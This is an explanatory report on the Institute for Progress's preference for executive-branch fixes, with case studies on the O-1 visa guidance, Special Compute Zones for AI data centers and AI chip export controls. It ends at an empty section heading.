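# Concrete Administrative Fixes Before Sweeping AI Laws: The Institute for Progress Approach

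## What the approach is and how a proposal is made

The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a nonpartisan think tank in Washington, D.C. It works on science funding, high-skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure and emerging technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). IFP favors proposals that a named official can carry out. Many of them are administrative fixes, which are changes the executive branch can make under existing law by order, rule, guidance or spending decision. Sweeping AI legislation, by contrast, is a single statute that sets general duties for AI developers or users, such as the European Union's AI Act.

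Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney founded IFP in 2021 and launched it publicly on January 20, 2022. Both had worked at the Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left think tank, and earlier at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University. In *Progress Is a Policy Choice* (2022), the institute's launch essay, they described its mission as speeding up scientific, technological and industrial progress "while safeguarding humanity's future". They blamed much of America's slowdown on government, which they said had spent fifty years adding veto points and had neglected its own capacity to carry things out.

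Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, provided much of IFP's early funding. Its grant page, *Institute for Progress — Policy Research*, lists $2.2 million in October 2021, before the launch, and a further $9.3 million over three years from 2023. Pablo's Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry, *Institute for Progress*, names Emergent Ventures, the Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, and the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried as other donors as of July 2022. Bankman-Fried's philanthropic fund, the Future Fund, gave $480,000. IFP's *Team* page adds the Sloan and Smith Richardson foundations and Arnold Ventures, and states that IFP does not accept money from corporations or foreign governments. Most of the funding is not tied to specific projects, so staff can switch subjects when an opportunity appears.

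In July 2026 Watney left to run public policy at Coefficient Giving, where he oversees its work on US AI policy, but he remains on IFP's board. In *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), Coefficient Giving credited IFP with an "incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact", meaning impact that would not have happened without IFP's work. Coefficient Giving funds IFP and made this claim while announcing that it had hired IFP's co-founder.

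### What an agency can do without Congress

Congress usually writes statutes in general terms and leaves federal agencies to fill in the details. An agency can publish guidance on how it reads a statute, or issue regulations, normally after inviting public comment on a draft. It can also choose how to spend money Congress has provided, within any limits Congress set, and a law that covers every agency lets it offer prizes of up to $50 million. The president can direct all of this through an executive order, a written instruction to agencies that a later president can revoke.

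Only Congress can appropriate money, raise the annual limit on green cards or create a new visa category. Requiring every AI developer to test its models, and fining those that don't, would ordinarily need a statute too. For example, when the Biden administration changed several visa policies in January 2022, the Computing Research Association, in *Biden Administration Announces Immigration Actions to Attract STEM Talent* (2022), described "technical tweaks" and noted that broad reform would take legislation. Schwarber (2022), in *White House Tweaks Visa Rules to Attract Scientists, Seeks Broader Reforms*, called the changes minor and pointed to the larger question then before Congress of whether to exempt graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) from the green card caps.

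IFP comes closest to stating a rule in the FAQ on its team page, where it says that its staff choose issues that are important, tractable and neglected, and that they apply the same test within a topic. As an example, it compares "pushing for comprehensive immigration reform in Congress" with "clarifying executive actions on underleveraged visa pathways". IFP doesn't say which is better, but the second clearly meets the test better, because plenty of people already push for comprehensive reform and Congress has been deadlocked on it for years.

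IFP itself used those words about visas, and its launch essay describes work with agencies as "arguably even more important" than work on bills. Outsiders used the words "technical tweaks" and "minor." The idea that administrative fixes should come before sweeping AI laws is also an outside interpretation of what IFP does. The FAQ does not rank them that way for AI, and the launch essay calls for both legislation and executive action on immigration.

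How specific a proposal is, how large its effect would be, and which branch of government has to act are separate questions, and the term "administrative fix" covers only the last. *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, which the Institute for Progress published in October 2026, claims that existing federal powers could double that lead by the end of 2027, which would be an enormous effect without a new law. The same month, the institute published an explainer on a permitting bill that it called the most comprehensive yet, and a bill needs Congress however precise its clauses are. An executive branch report on research gaps needs no law and may change nothing at all. "Incremental" describes visa guidance well but is a poor description of Special Compute Zones, the institute's proposed regions where government would speed up power and permits for AI data centers in return for security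 commitments.

Two older works help explain this approach, though neither appears in the launch essay. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) that officials never know enough to rank all their values, list every option and trace every consequence. He thought they do, and should, compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, pick one, watch the result and adjust. His case depends on mistakes staying small enough to correct. John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), asked why governments take up some ideas and ignore others. He described problems, policy ideas and political events as mostly separate streams until a crisis, an election or a deadline opens a "policy window". A policy entrepreneur, someone who develops a policy idea and works to get government to adopt it, then attaches a ready-made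 solution to a current problem. Windows close fast, so there is little time to start drafting after one opens. Kingdon accepted only part of Lindblom's account. He agreed that specialists may refine their options gradually, but thought issues often reach the government's agenda suddenly.

### From an issue to a signed document

Much of the practical know-how comes from people around IFP. Tom Kalil spent 16 years in the Clinton and Obama White Houses and now runs Renaissance Philanthropy, which advises donors. He suggested the idea for *Statecraft*, a newsletter of interviews with officials about how they got something done, which IFP helped launch. Dan Correa of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a Washington nonprofit that coaches people in writing policy memos, sits on IFP's board. These people are allies of IFP who believe in the craft they describe, and they tell more stories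 of success than of failure.

IFP starts by choosing an issue that is important (success would matter), tractable (there is an opening now), and neglected (few others are already working on it). The scores are matters of judgment. In a podcast interview with Hanania days after the launch, Stapp conceded that immigration was among the less tractable of IFP's issues. The founders took it on because the stakes were so high, then narrowed it to skilled workers, where polls showed majority support in both parties. The test can mislead. An issue may look neglected because it is hopeless, and favoring tractable issues pulls a think tank toward whatever current officials already want.

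The next step is to find the legal authority. Amy Nice, an immigration lawyer who joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in June 2021, gave an example in Statecraft's *How to reform high skilled immigration*. Universities and hospitals were the main users of the J-1 exchange visa for researchers. Nice read the statute and the State Department's regulations and thought that companies could use it too. She found that a main reason they had not was that nobody had thought of it. A court may reject an agency's reading of the law, and that risk grew in 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges need not defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute.

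A proposal must also name who has to act. Kalil's thought experiment for this is to imagine a magic laptop on which any press release you write comes true. The release needs a headline, some context, and a short account of each participant's part, phrased as "organization A takes action B to achieve goal C". The only constraint is plausibility, meaning that each organization must be both willing and able to do its part. In the Obama White House, Kalil put the question differently: if the president offered to call anyone on the planet for you, whom should he call, and what should he ask them to do? Kalil devised the exercise because visitors kept telling him that their subject deserved more attention but could not always say what they wanted the administration to do.

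In *Turning big ideas into real-world impact*, FAS asks prospective authors for much the same things: the idea and its evidence, the problem, the reason to act now, the decision-maker, the specific steps that person would take, and what success would make possible. A proposal can include all of these and still be wrong, because the proposed action may not achieve its goal. Kalil lists this as a risk of his method. He warns against pushing a solution without reasonable evidence that it works, and prefers small grants for new ideas, with large grants only after rigorous evaluation.

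Officials act through documents, so a policy entrepreneur tries to write the document that the proposed action requires. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Policy Entrepreneurship* explains that a new regulation needs a published draft, a round of public comment and a final text. Its example is the International Entrepreneur Rule, which lets some foreign founders stay in the United States temporarily. A joint research program may need a call for applications and an agreement between agencies. In Statecraft's *Three Principles for Running a White House Office*, Kalil advised asking who has the document open on their screen. He also described a typical mistake, in which someone decides to write a report on gaps in federal research, holds workshops, spends months clearing the text with other agencies and puts it online, but the problem remains unsolved.

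A proposal can fail at this point for lack of money. When Kalil wanted an agency to work on something, he would ask whether it had an expert in the field, then whether it had the budget to hire one, and finally whether it would provide a desk and a phone for an expert it didn't have to pay. A larger program needs a line in the president's budget, so its supporters have to persuade the Office of Management and Budget to include it. The president's budget is only a request, and Congress may refuse it.

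A finished draft often has to wait for an opening, such as the State of the Union address, the budget, or a must-pass bill, one of the annual defense and spending measures to which members of Congress attach smaller provisions. FAS prepared 100 proposals in 2019 for whoever won the presidency the next year. *The Launch Sequence*, IFP's later collection of AI projects, also prepares ideas in advance. While a proposal waits, it can be lost. Party leaders trade provisions away in the last days before a vote, and an idea without support among the staff is easy to drop, though Stapp thinks too much public attention can also kill one.

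Stapp told Hanania that the median congressional staffer is about 25 and the median House staff salary is under $60,000, while the main drafters are older and work mostly in committee and leadership offices. IFP offers staffers time and expertise, which political scientists call a legislative subsidy. Stapp said this works only where the staffer's goals overlap with the think tank's, and that an outsider who tries to drive the process becomes "an annoying voice in the room". This kind of help leaves few traces, and he called its effect on policy extremely hard to measure. In agencies, the most common failure is that an official agrees to do something, hits an obstacle and tells nobody, and the White House assumes the work is on track. Kalil's remedy was to end each meeting by agreeing on the very next step, and then to check that it had been done.

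### The O-1 visa guidance of January 2022

Congress created the O-1 visa in 1990 for people of extraordinary ability. The O-1A branch covers science, education, business and athletics. It has no annual cap, unlike the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, which the government awards by lottery. The regulation requires either a major award on the level of a Nobel Prize or evidence under three of eight criteria, and many scientists gave up when they read the Nobel comparison. In more than thirty years, Nice said, the immigration agency had never explained how someone with a STEM doctorate might qualify. Stapp said applications often ran to about 400 pages because nobody knew what they had to prove.

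Nice arrived at the White House with a short list of problems, including this one. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) set up a working group that went through the eight criteria and wrote examples for each. Across her projects, Nice supplied research and analysis herself, and much of it ended up in the agencies' documents. The resulting update, which the administration announced on January 21, 2022, left the statute and the eight criteria unchanged. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Actions to Attract STEM Talent* (2022), it gave examples of acceptable evidence and made clear that applicants could offer comparable evidence where a criterion did not suit their occupation.

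IFP had launched the day before. Nice joined it after leaving government, and she does not credit it with any part in the change. The case therefore illustrates the method but is not evidence of IFP's impact. Nice said her projects "probably wouldn't have happened" without her.

Supporters often put the effect at 30%. In a December 2023 post, Stapp called the change a major win and quoted a report that O-1A awards had risen by almost 30% in the first year. Marginal Revolution's *U.S. high-skilled immigration* (2023) reproduced the post. Renaissance Philanthropy makes the stronger claim that a new rule "led to a 30% increase in O-1 visa use". USCIS's *STEM-Related Petition Trends* gives the official count by federal fiscal year, which runs from October to September.

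| Fiscal year | O-1A petitions received | All approvals | STEM approvals | Non-STEM approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5,420 | 4,810 | 2,130 | 2,520 |
| 2019 | 7,540 | 6,670 | 3,270 | 3,290 |
| 2020 | 7,780 | 6,680 | 3,400 | 3,110 |
| 2021 | 7,710 | 7,320 | 3,550 | 3,410 |
| 2022 | 9,970 | 9,120 | 4,570 | 4,140 |
| 2023 | 10,010 | 9,490 | 4,560 | 4,380 |

The figure is about right for STEM approvals, which rose 29% from 2021 to 2022, while approvals of all O-1A petitions rose 25%. The STEM number was flat in 2023. A heading in the USCIS fact sheet gives a 33% rise for that year, but the agency's own table contradicts it.

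The guidance may have caused about a quarter of the rise in STEM approvals, but that estimate is uncertain. The guidance focused on STEM, yet non-STEM approvals also rose 21% that year. If STEM approvals had grown only at that rate, they would have reached about 4,310, which leaves about 260 of the 1,020 additional approvals for the guidance to explain. STEM approvals grew faster than non-STEM approvals by 7 percentage points in 2022, but the gap was 9 points in 2020 and 23 points in 2019, with no new guidance in either year. Nearly four months of fiscal 2022 had also passed before the announcement, and the end of pandemic travel bans may have raised approvals in both groups.

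The comparison could also undercount. USCIS sorts petitions by job title, so a scientist who files as the chief executive of a startup may be counted as non-STEM, and business applicants could use the new examples too. The pattern does fit Nice and Stapp's account. Petitions had been flat for three years, then jumped and stayed up, while the approval rate hardly moved (91% in 2021, 94% in 2022, 92% in 2023). More people applied, and the agency did not become much more lenient. The guidance probably helped, but these figures cannot show that it produced the whole 29%, and "led to" is a stronger claim than anyone has demonstrated. Even if the guidance caused the whole gain, that is about a thousand STEM approvals a year, compared with the 85,000 new H-1B places that Congress allows.

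The change cost little and needed no vote, and a change like it can be undone the same way. On the same day in January 2022, USCIS also clarified the national interest waiver, which lets some professionals petition for a green card without an employer. Waiver petitions rose from 14,610 in fiscal 2021 to 39,810 in 2023, though Congress's cap on green cards did not change. The approval rate then fell from 90% to 80% in a year. The law firm Green and Spiegel's *USCIS Issues O-1A and NIW Updates Following January 2022 Policy Guidance* suggests that lawyers and clients may have been testing the guidance on doubtful cases. *O-1A Visa*, a marketing page from the law firm Legal Services Incorporated, puts the waiver approval rate at 36% by the last quarter of 2025, compared with 92% for the O-1.

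The January 2022 package also added 22 fields of study to Optional Practical Training, which lets foreign STEM graduates work in the United States for up to three years. By October 2026, IFP's immigration staff were writing against a Department of Homeland Security proposal to charge a $100,000 fee on the program.

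## Data centers: faster power in exchange for security

Special Compute Zones are the most detailed example of the Institute for Progress (IFP) method in AI policy. IFP proposed them in early 2025, in the last part of the series *Compute in America*. Companies that accepted security commitments would get power and permits faster for AI clusters, groups of linked computers that can train a single model. Each cluster would draw at least 5 gigawatts (GW), about as much as several nuclear power plants produce and roughly 50 times what the largest AI clusters then used.

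### The bargain

Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning a 5 GW supercomputer for as early as 2028, and IFP thought the American power system could not supply it in time. A new transmission line took ten years on average, and federal environmental reviews could delay a power plant for years. GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. Gulf states were offering AI companies cheap fuel and government money to build there.

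IFP also worried about theft. Training a powerful model is very expensive, but a foreign government that steals one can run it fairly cheaply. IFP argued that companies were spending too little on defenses against state-backed hackers because any company that stopped to build strong defenses would fall behind its competitors. IFP called this a market failure, since the public also suffers if an adversary gets a dangerous model.

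The proposal uses the power shortage to solve the security problem. Its cost example shows why companies might accept. A data center built around Nvidia's H100 chip cost about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over a four-year life. Each chip draws 0.7 kilowatts at its peak. IFP assumed that it runs at 80% of that on average, that cooling and other overheads add a quarter, and that electricity costs 9 cents per kilowatt-hour:

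0.7 × 0.8 × 1.25 × 8,760 hours × $0.09 = $552 a year

Electricity therefore costs about 5% as much as the hardware, and leaving a chip idle for a year wastes as much money as about twenty years of its electricity would cost. A company could pay double for electricity for four years and still break even if doing so got its chips running ten weeks sooner. On the same assumptions, a 5 GW cluster would hold about 5.7 million chips, and a year's delay would waste about $64 billion.

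These calculations assume that the company has already bought the chips. A company that expects a delay can order them later, in which case it still loses time against competitors but doesn't lose the value of idle hardware. The example shows why speed is worth a great deal to an AI company, but not exactly how much.

### The levers and their legal basis

IFP wanted the president to appoint an AI data center "czar" to coordinate the agencies and deal with industry. It cited no statute for this, and a president hardly needs one to appoint an adviser. But Congress has given the departments the power to issue permits and sign leases, so a czar without the president's attention can do little beyond convening the agencies.

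The departments of Energy, Interior and Defense and the General Services Administration would list federal land suitable for data centers, especially near existing power lines or nuclear sites. They can already lease much of it. For acquiring more, IFP pointed to section 161g of the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the Energy Department buy, lease or condemn property, but conceded that any purchase must serve the act's mostly nuclear purposes. Building on federal land also triggers the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions before approving them. A project on private land with no federal money may avoid that review.

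The Defense Production Act gives the president power over industry for national defense. Title I lets the government order manufacturers to fill certain contracts first, and IFP wanted to use it for turbines, transformers and switchgear. Data centers would get this equipment sooner, but other buyers would wait longer unless factories also expanded. Title III allows loans and purchases "without regard to the limitations of existing law". IFP thought this wording might let agencies shorten or waive NEPA review, and even override state and local zoning. It admitted that projects under the act had until then gone through NEPA review, which federal regulations required.

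Categorical exclusions have a firmer legal basis. An agency can exempt a class of actions from full NEPA review if they normally have no significant effect on the environment, and since 2023 agencies have been able to adopt each other's exclusions. Full environmental impact statements finished in 2012 took an average of 4.6 years, while the Energy Department typically handled an exclusion in a day or two. But a multi-gigawatt gas plant plainly has significant effects. IFP mainly proposed exclusions for early steps, such as design, site surveys and buying materials, and for work on previously disturbed land.

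Those early steps matter because a reactor developer may have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars before the environmental review ends and a federal loan pays out. The Energy Department's Loan Programs Office can guarantee up to $250 billion for reusing old energy sites under section 1706 of the Energy Policy Act, and it also lends to new technologies that banks avoid. A small-reactor project in Utah collapsed after the price of its power rose by about half. IFP's exclusions would let the office release money in stages.

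Finally, agencies would attach security conditions to this help, as the Commerce Department did with its semiconductor subsidies, which it can take back from companies that break the terms. IFP listed existing standards, including the Defense Department's highest cybersecurity certification for contractors and the strictest federal baseline for cloud services. It conceded that these would not stop the most sophisticated attackers, so it also asked intelligence agencies to vet staff, track shipments and test defenses by attacking them. The conditions would bind only companies that want the help, so a developer with its own land, power and financing could ignore them.

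### Two executive orders

President Biden had already ordered a version of this bargain in Executive Order 14141, which he signed on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office. IFP wrote its proposal partly in response. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), Biden told the Defense and Energy departments to find at least three sites each, if possible, and lease them for AI data centers that would run at full capacity by the end of 2027.

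Under the security terms, companies on federal sites would have to follow government standards for protecting their buildings, equipment and model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model). They would also have to disclose their investors and help the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing body, evaluate models for national security risks. The Defense Department was to write further rules for protecting computing hardware, with penalties. All of these requirements applied only as far as existing law allowed.

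IFP criticized the order for having no comprehensive plan to speed up permits and no remedy for the turbine shortage, for requiring clean energy, and for setting security requirements that were too weak. The complaint about permits is partly unfair, since Biden had also ordered a shared environmental review for all the sites and set a goal of issuing every construction permit by the end of 2025. The complaint about energy is stronger. The order counted gas plants as clean only if they captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide, and IFP thought that ordinary gas turbines had to supply much of the power in the near term.

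The Institute for Progress (2025) cut the proposal to five steps in its March 2025 submission to the White House, but still offered faster power in exchange for security. The submission responded to the Trump administration's request for ideas for an AI Action Plan. The administration published the plan on July 23, 2025. It lists more than 90 federal actions under the headings of innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security, according to a summary by the law firm Skadden, *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025).

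On the same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The table compares the order with IFP's proposal.

| IFP's proposal | Executive Order 14318 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | Divides the work among several agencies | Dropped |
| Federal land | Energy and Interior offer sites, Defense leases land on bases | Adopted |
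| Defense Production Act | No mention | Dropped |
| Exclusions from environmental review | New exclusions, and a presumption that aid below half of a project's cost needs no NEPA review | Adopted and widened |
| Federal finance | Commerce leads an initiative that may include loans, grants and tax incentives | Changed |
| Gas as well as clean power | Covers gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment | Adopted, with coal added |
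| Clusters of at least 5 GW | Data centers above 100 megawatts | Changed |
| Security conditions | No duty to protect AI models | Dropped |

Trump kept the faster permits but dropped the security conditions. He also revoked Biden's order, so the government ended up asking less of companies than it had before IFP made its proposal. The new order requires financial support to be consistent with protecting national security and makes leases on military bases subject to "security and force protection considerations", but neither provision requires a company to protect its model weights.

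The overlap on land and permits is weak evidence of IFP's influence. Biden had already opened federal land, and Trump wanted to cut regulation, so he had his own reasons to loosen environmental review. Trump left out the security conditions, which were the distinctive part of IFP's bargain. IFP's own cost example suggests that this was a lost opportunity, because companies that value speed so highly might have accepted substantial security requirements in exchange for it.

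Agencies can still write security terms into individual leases. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) described commitments on electricity prices for a data center planned at the department's site in Paducah, Kentucky, but none on protecting AI models, though the lease may contain terms that the press release omits. The Army mostly demands power and computing in return for land. In November 2026 it invited bids for sites on nine bases, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers*, reported that developers must be able to keep a base running for 14 days if the public grid fails.

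### What had been built by late 2026

Biden's schedule called for construction to start by January 2026. By November 2026, the Energy Department's largest project, at a former uranium enrichment plant near Portsmouth, Ohio, had reached land clearing. The developer, SB Energy, plans a 10 GW complex there. Shillcock (2026), in *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site*, described six years of construction.

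Officials broke ground on the federal site in March 2026. Forster (2026), in *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*, found that SB Energy then sought permits to build on private land next to it. By November, the company had halved the area in its application to less than 500 acres, partly to avoid a cultural site, and the change delayed a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. The company said grading was beginning, construction of the first 800 megawatts would start by the end of the year, and capacity would start coming online in 2028.

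The power supply was further behind. *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an investment newsletter, reported that satellite images up to November 10 showed cleared ground but no foundations. It also quoted a company filing in which SB Energy described the gas plants meant to supply the campus as "not yet financed or constructed". Faster environmental review can't fix that. IFP had wanted to use the Defense Production Act for this kind of shortage, but priority orders for turbines would not have financed the plants either.

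Other sites were at earlier stages. The Paducah project, announced in July 2026, would include 1.8 GW of data centers and 2 GW of new gas generation and be completed in 2031. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) reported that the Energy Department had also picked a contractor to negotiate a lease at its Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The department had asked for proposals for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in October 2025, but by August 2026 it was turning them down to concentrate on Portsmouth and Paducah. Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department had yet to complete and sign the leases for those two sites.

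The Army may open its data centers first. In March 2026 it chose developers for projects of about $2 billion each at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. 李's *以土地换算力* ("Trading Land for Computing Power") lists planned opening dates of fiscal 2027 for Fort Bliss and fiscal 2029 for Dugway.

None of the Energy Department's projects looks likely to meet Biden's target of full operation by the end of 2027, and none is a finished example of the zone IFP described, though sixteen months is a short time to judge an order about power plants and construction.

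### Pollution, the courts and local consent

Environmental groups object to the pollution and the speed. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy has called for an 18-month national pause to give governments time to write rules on pollution, cost and risk. IFP responds that cleaner sources need more time, so gas has to fill the gap while federal loans bring geothermal and nuclear power to market. It also stresses that projects excluded from NEPA review must still obey substantive laws such as the Clean Water Act.

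That defense of the exclusions is fair, but other parts of the proposal go much further. IFP suggested using an Endangered Species Act exemption that lets a project proceed regardless of its effect on a species if the secretary of defense finds this necessary for national security. IFP also thought the Defense Production Act might override state environmental rules.

Those ideas also carry the most legal risk. IFP expected judges to defer to the government on national security, citing *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii*, a 1981 Supreme Court case about whether the Navy had to publish an environmental study of a site that might store nuclear weapons. A commercial data center is a very different kind of project. IFP also noted that the first Trump administration lost many lawsuits over its regulations because it had acted in haste. A lawsuit that stops construction would take away the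 zones' main benefit, speed. Trump's order took less legal risk by relying on exclusions and existing permitting law.

IFP's weakest answer is to the objection about local consent. It favored federal land partly because "local control is limited" there, and it suggested classifying some environmental documents, which would make projects harder to challenge in court. In its March submission, IFP argued that concentrating on a few regions reduces the number of parties who have to agree. That may be more efficient, but it gives residents no more say. Biden's order had at least directed agencies to favor sites near communities that wanted a data center.

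The administration has used federal land much as critics feared. *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, describes overcoming local opposition as one of the policy's aims. *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*, an article in the left-wing magazine *In These Times*, accuses officials and technology companies of using "national security" to override opponents.

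Opposition to data centers was growing quickly in 2026. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reported that about three in five adults in an August University of Pennsylvania poll opposed new data centers in their area, a sharp increase over about four months. The two counties around Oak Ridge adopted two-year moratoriums. By late November, protests had spread across the country, and demonstrators were demanding more openness about planned projects and their effects on the environment and residents' health.

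Local zoning generally doesn't bind the federal government on its own land, but moving a project there doesn't exempt it from state regulation. SB Energy needs permits from Ohio's environmental agency for the private land at Portsmouth, and Kentucky's utility regulators must approve the contract that would supply Paducah with power.

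## Chip exports and ready-made AI projects

Chip exports suit IFP's method even better than data centers do, because one office can change most of the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the export controls that determine which AI chips companies may sell to which foreign buyers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS set the conditions for a license. Without a vote in Congress, BIS can publish a new rule, change how it judges license applications, or immediately stop a company's planned sale by sending an "is informed" letter notifying the company that the sale falls under existing restrictions.

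### Conditional export controls

BIS restricted AI chip exports to China and a few other countries in 2022. Smugglers got around the rules by buying through third countries, and by January 2025 BIS had extended some form of restriction to all but 18 countries. Tao Burga, a fellow at IFP, argued in *The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook* (2025) that such broad bans push friendly countries toward foreign suppliers and do nothing about a chip once a smuggler has it. IFP published the collection with the Foundation for American Innovation, American Compass and the NAIA Foundation.

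Burga wanted chip export limits to depend on how secure a chip is. An exception for small orders let any company in a partly restricted country import up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, each year without a license. Those chips cost about $42.5 million, and a smuggler could set up another shell company for a few thousand dollars. Burga proposed cutting the limit to 200 in less trusted countries and likely smuggling routes, including India, Malaysia and Singapore. The limit would stay at 1,700 for chips BIS had certified as secure, which would give chip makers a commercial reason to build in security.

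One feature that could earn certification is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Burga said advanced chips could already do this. A smuggler could take a chip offline, but the missing replies would alert BIS. Faking replies from thousands of chips would be hard for anyone except a hostile government that possessed the chips, so Burga ruled out selling even certified chips to China.

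He also drafted the text of the rule. Location checks would count toward certification 60 days after publication, and features that slow down a misused chip would count after 10 months. Because BIS is short of staff, chip companies would have to prove that their security worked. If it failed, buyers would still face the old limit of 1,700, so the controls would be no weaker than before.

The draft was soon out of date. In May 2025, the month the collection appeared, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the January framework that contained the exception. In July, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring part of the idea, location checks on advanced chips.

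### The H20 and H200 decisions

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to stay under American performance limits. By early 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million of them for more than $16 billion. IFP argued in *The H20 Problem* that the limits had fallen behind the technology. The H20 was slow at training models but 20% faster than the banned H100 at inference, which means running an existing model. By then, developers were also using inference to improve models, for example by having a model generate training data or practice on problems.

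IFP also thought the order probably broke existing rules. BIS forbade selling such chips to China for use in a "supercomputer", and IFP calculated that any site with more than about 2,700 H20s would count as one. To comply, the buyers would have needed to spread their chips over roughly 500 data centers, although AI work runs far better in large clusters. This evidence was circumstantial, and IFP admitted that an innocent explanation was possible in theory. But the evidence gave BIS grounds to send an "is informed" letter immediately. IFP wanted BIS to follow the letter with a permanent rule on inference chips.

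Leicht took the opposite view in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*. He argued that a country with only H20s could not build a competitive frontier model, and that a ban would signal to China a wider aim than keeping it from the frontier. His distinction between chips for developing models and chips for using them has become harder to maintain as developers rely more on inference, but his point about the signal to China doesn't depend on that distinction.

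Shortly after IFP published, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it H20 exports violated the supercomputer rule. IFP had made the same legal argument, but it may not have caused the decision. Its article cited reports that new rules covering the H20 might be ready. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* also called for a ban. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* described a camp that wanted export controls to cover inference chips after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive model.

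The ban lasted about three months, until the administration said in July 2025 that it would license H20 sales. Trump later refused to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a version of its newer Blackwell chip, but in December he approved sales of the H200. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* put the H200's processing power at more than six times the H20's. IFP had warned in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* that large sales would depart substantially from the administration's own strategy.

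BIS wrote the licensing policy for the H200 in January 2026. In *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy expected weak enforcement and estimated that the policy initially allowed exports of about 900,000 chips, which it equated with about two years of Chinese chip production. IFP's estimates of that production are very uncertain, so the true figure could be anywhere from one and a half to four years. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology judged the H200 well suited to training large models.

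IAPS pointed out that no law prevented the administration from allowing exports of Blackwell and even newer chips next, though Congress was considering bills to limit exports. Officials had the discretion to stop H20 exports with a letter, and the same discretion let them reverse that decision and allow more advanced chips.

### Advice on the AI Exports Program

The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants some exports to grow. In July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote packages of American chips, models and applications abroad, with federal loans, faster export licenses and diplomatic help. In December, IFP sent the department nine recommendations for this AI Exports Program.

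IFP preferred that American companies provide cloud services rather than sell chips, at least in countries that are not close allies. A cloud provider can check its customers and cut off access, but a chip seller loses control of the chips once they cross the border. IFP wanted minimum security standards where buyers did get large numbers of chips. It also suggested working with CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to develop tools that buyers could use to test American models themselves.

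The program's funding is limited. Its two likely lenders had about $305 billion for projects of every kind over six years, while the largest American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. IFP therefore recommended concentrating on contested markets such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, and judging success by whether data centers open and find customers. When IFP published its advice, the Commerce Department was months past its October 2025 deadline for inviting industry proposals.

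### The Launch Sequence

IFP sees export controls as a way to gain time. In *Preparing for Launch*, the foreword to *The Launch Sequence* (2025), Fist, Burga and Hwang argued that the controls cannot keep America ahead forever, so the country should use its lead to build technology that companies will not build fast enough themselves. IFP published 15 of the original 16 proposals in *The Launch Sequence* on August 11, 2025, and the last in September.

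The title refers to the order in which technologies arrive. AI that finds software flaws can help attackers exploit them or defenders fix them, and the damage depends partly on which side gets the AI first. As with data center security, companies may spend too little on defense because the public would bear much of the harm. Fist and colleagues cite Operation Warp Speed, the federal program that helped produce a Covid vaccine in nine months, as proof that government can speed up a defensive technology.

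They also accept the common criticism that too many AI safety proposals rely on "brittle, top-down control". Their example is a licensing regime for every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. They say little about why such a regime would be brittle, but they fault safety researchers for neglecting plans that assume dangerous capabilities will spread quickly. If those capabilities do spread, licensing the largest developers will not contain them. The argument is weaker for the period before then, when only a few companies have the most capable models and licensing could still cover them all.

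In January 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP) turned the collection into a rolling call for projects. Anyone can send a pitch of 200 to 400 words that explains the problem, why the market won't solve it, and what to build. IFP invites the best applicants to write an outline, then helps them turn it into a plan of under 2,000 words, with comments from outside experts. It expects this to take 8 to 14 weeks and pays authors $10,000 on publication. Someone who has an idea but no time to develop it can earn $1,000 if IFP publishes a plan based on it.

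IFP then introduces authors to donors or officials and helps them find someone to lead the project. The original proposals were mostly for the federal government, but the new call also covers projects that need only philanthropic money. The collection lists one plan added since the call opened, a May 2026 project on delivering gene therapies and other precision medicines to the right cells.

### X-Labs

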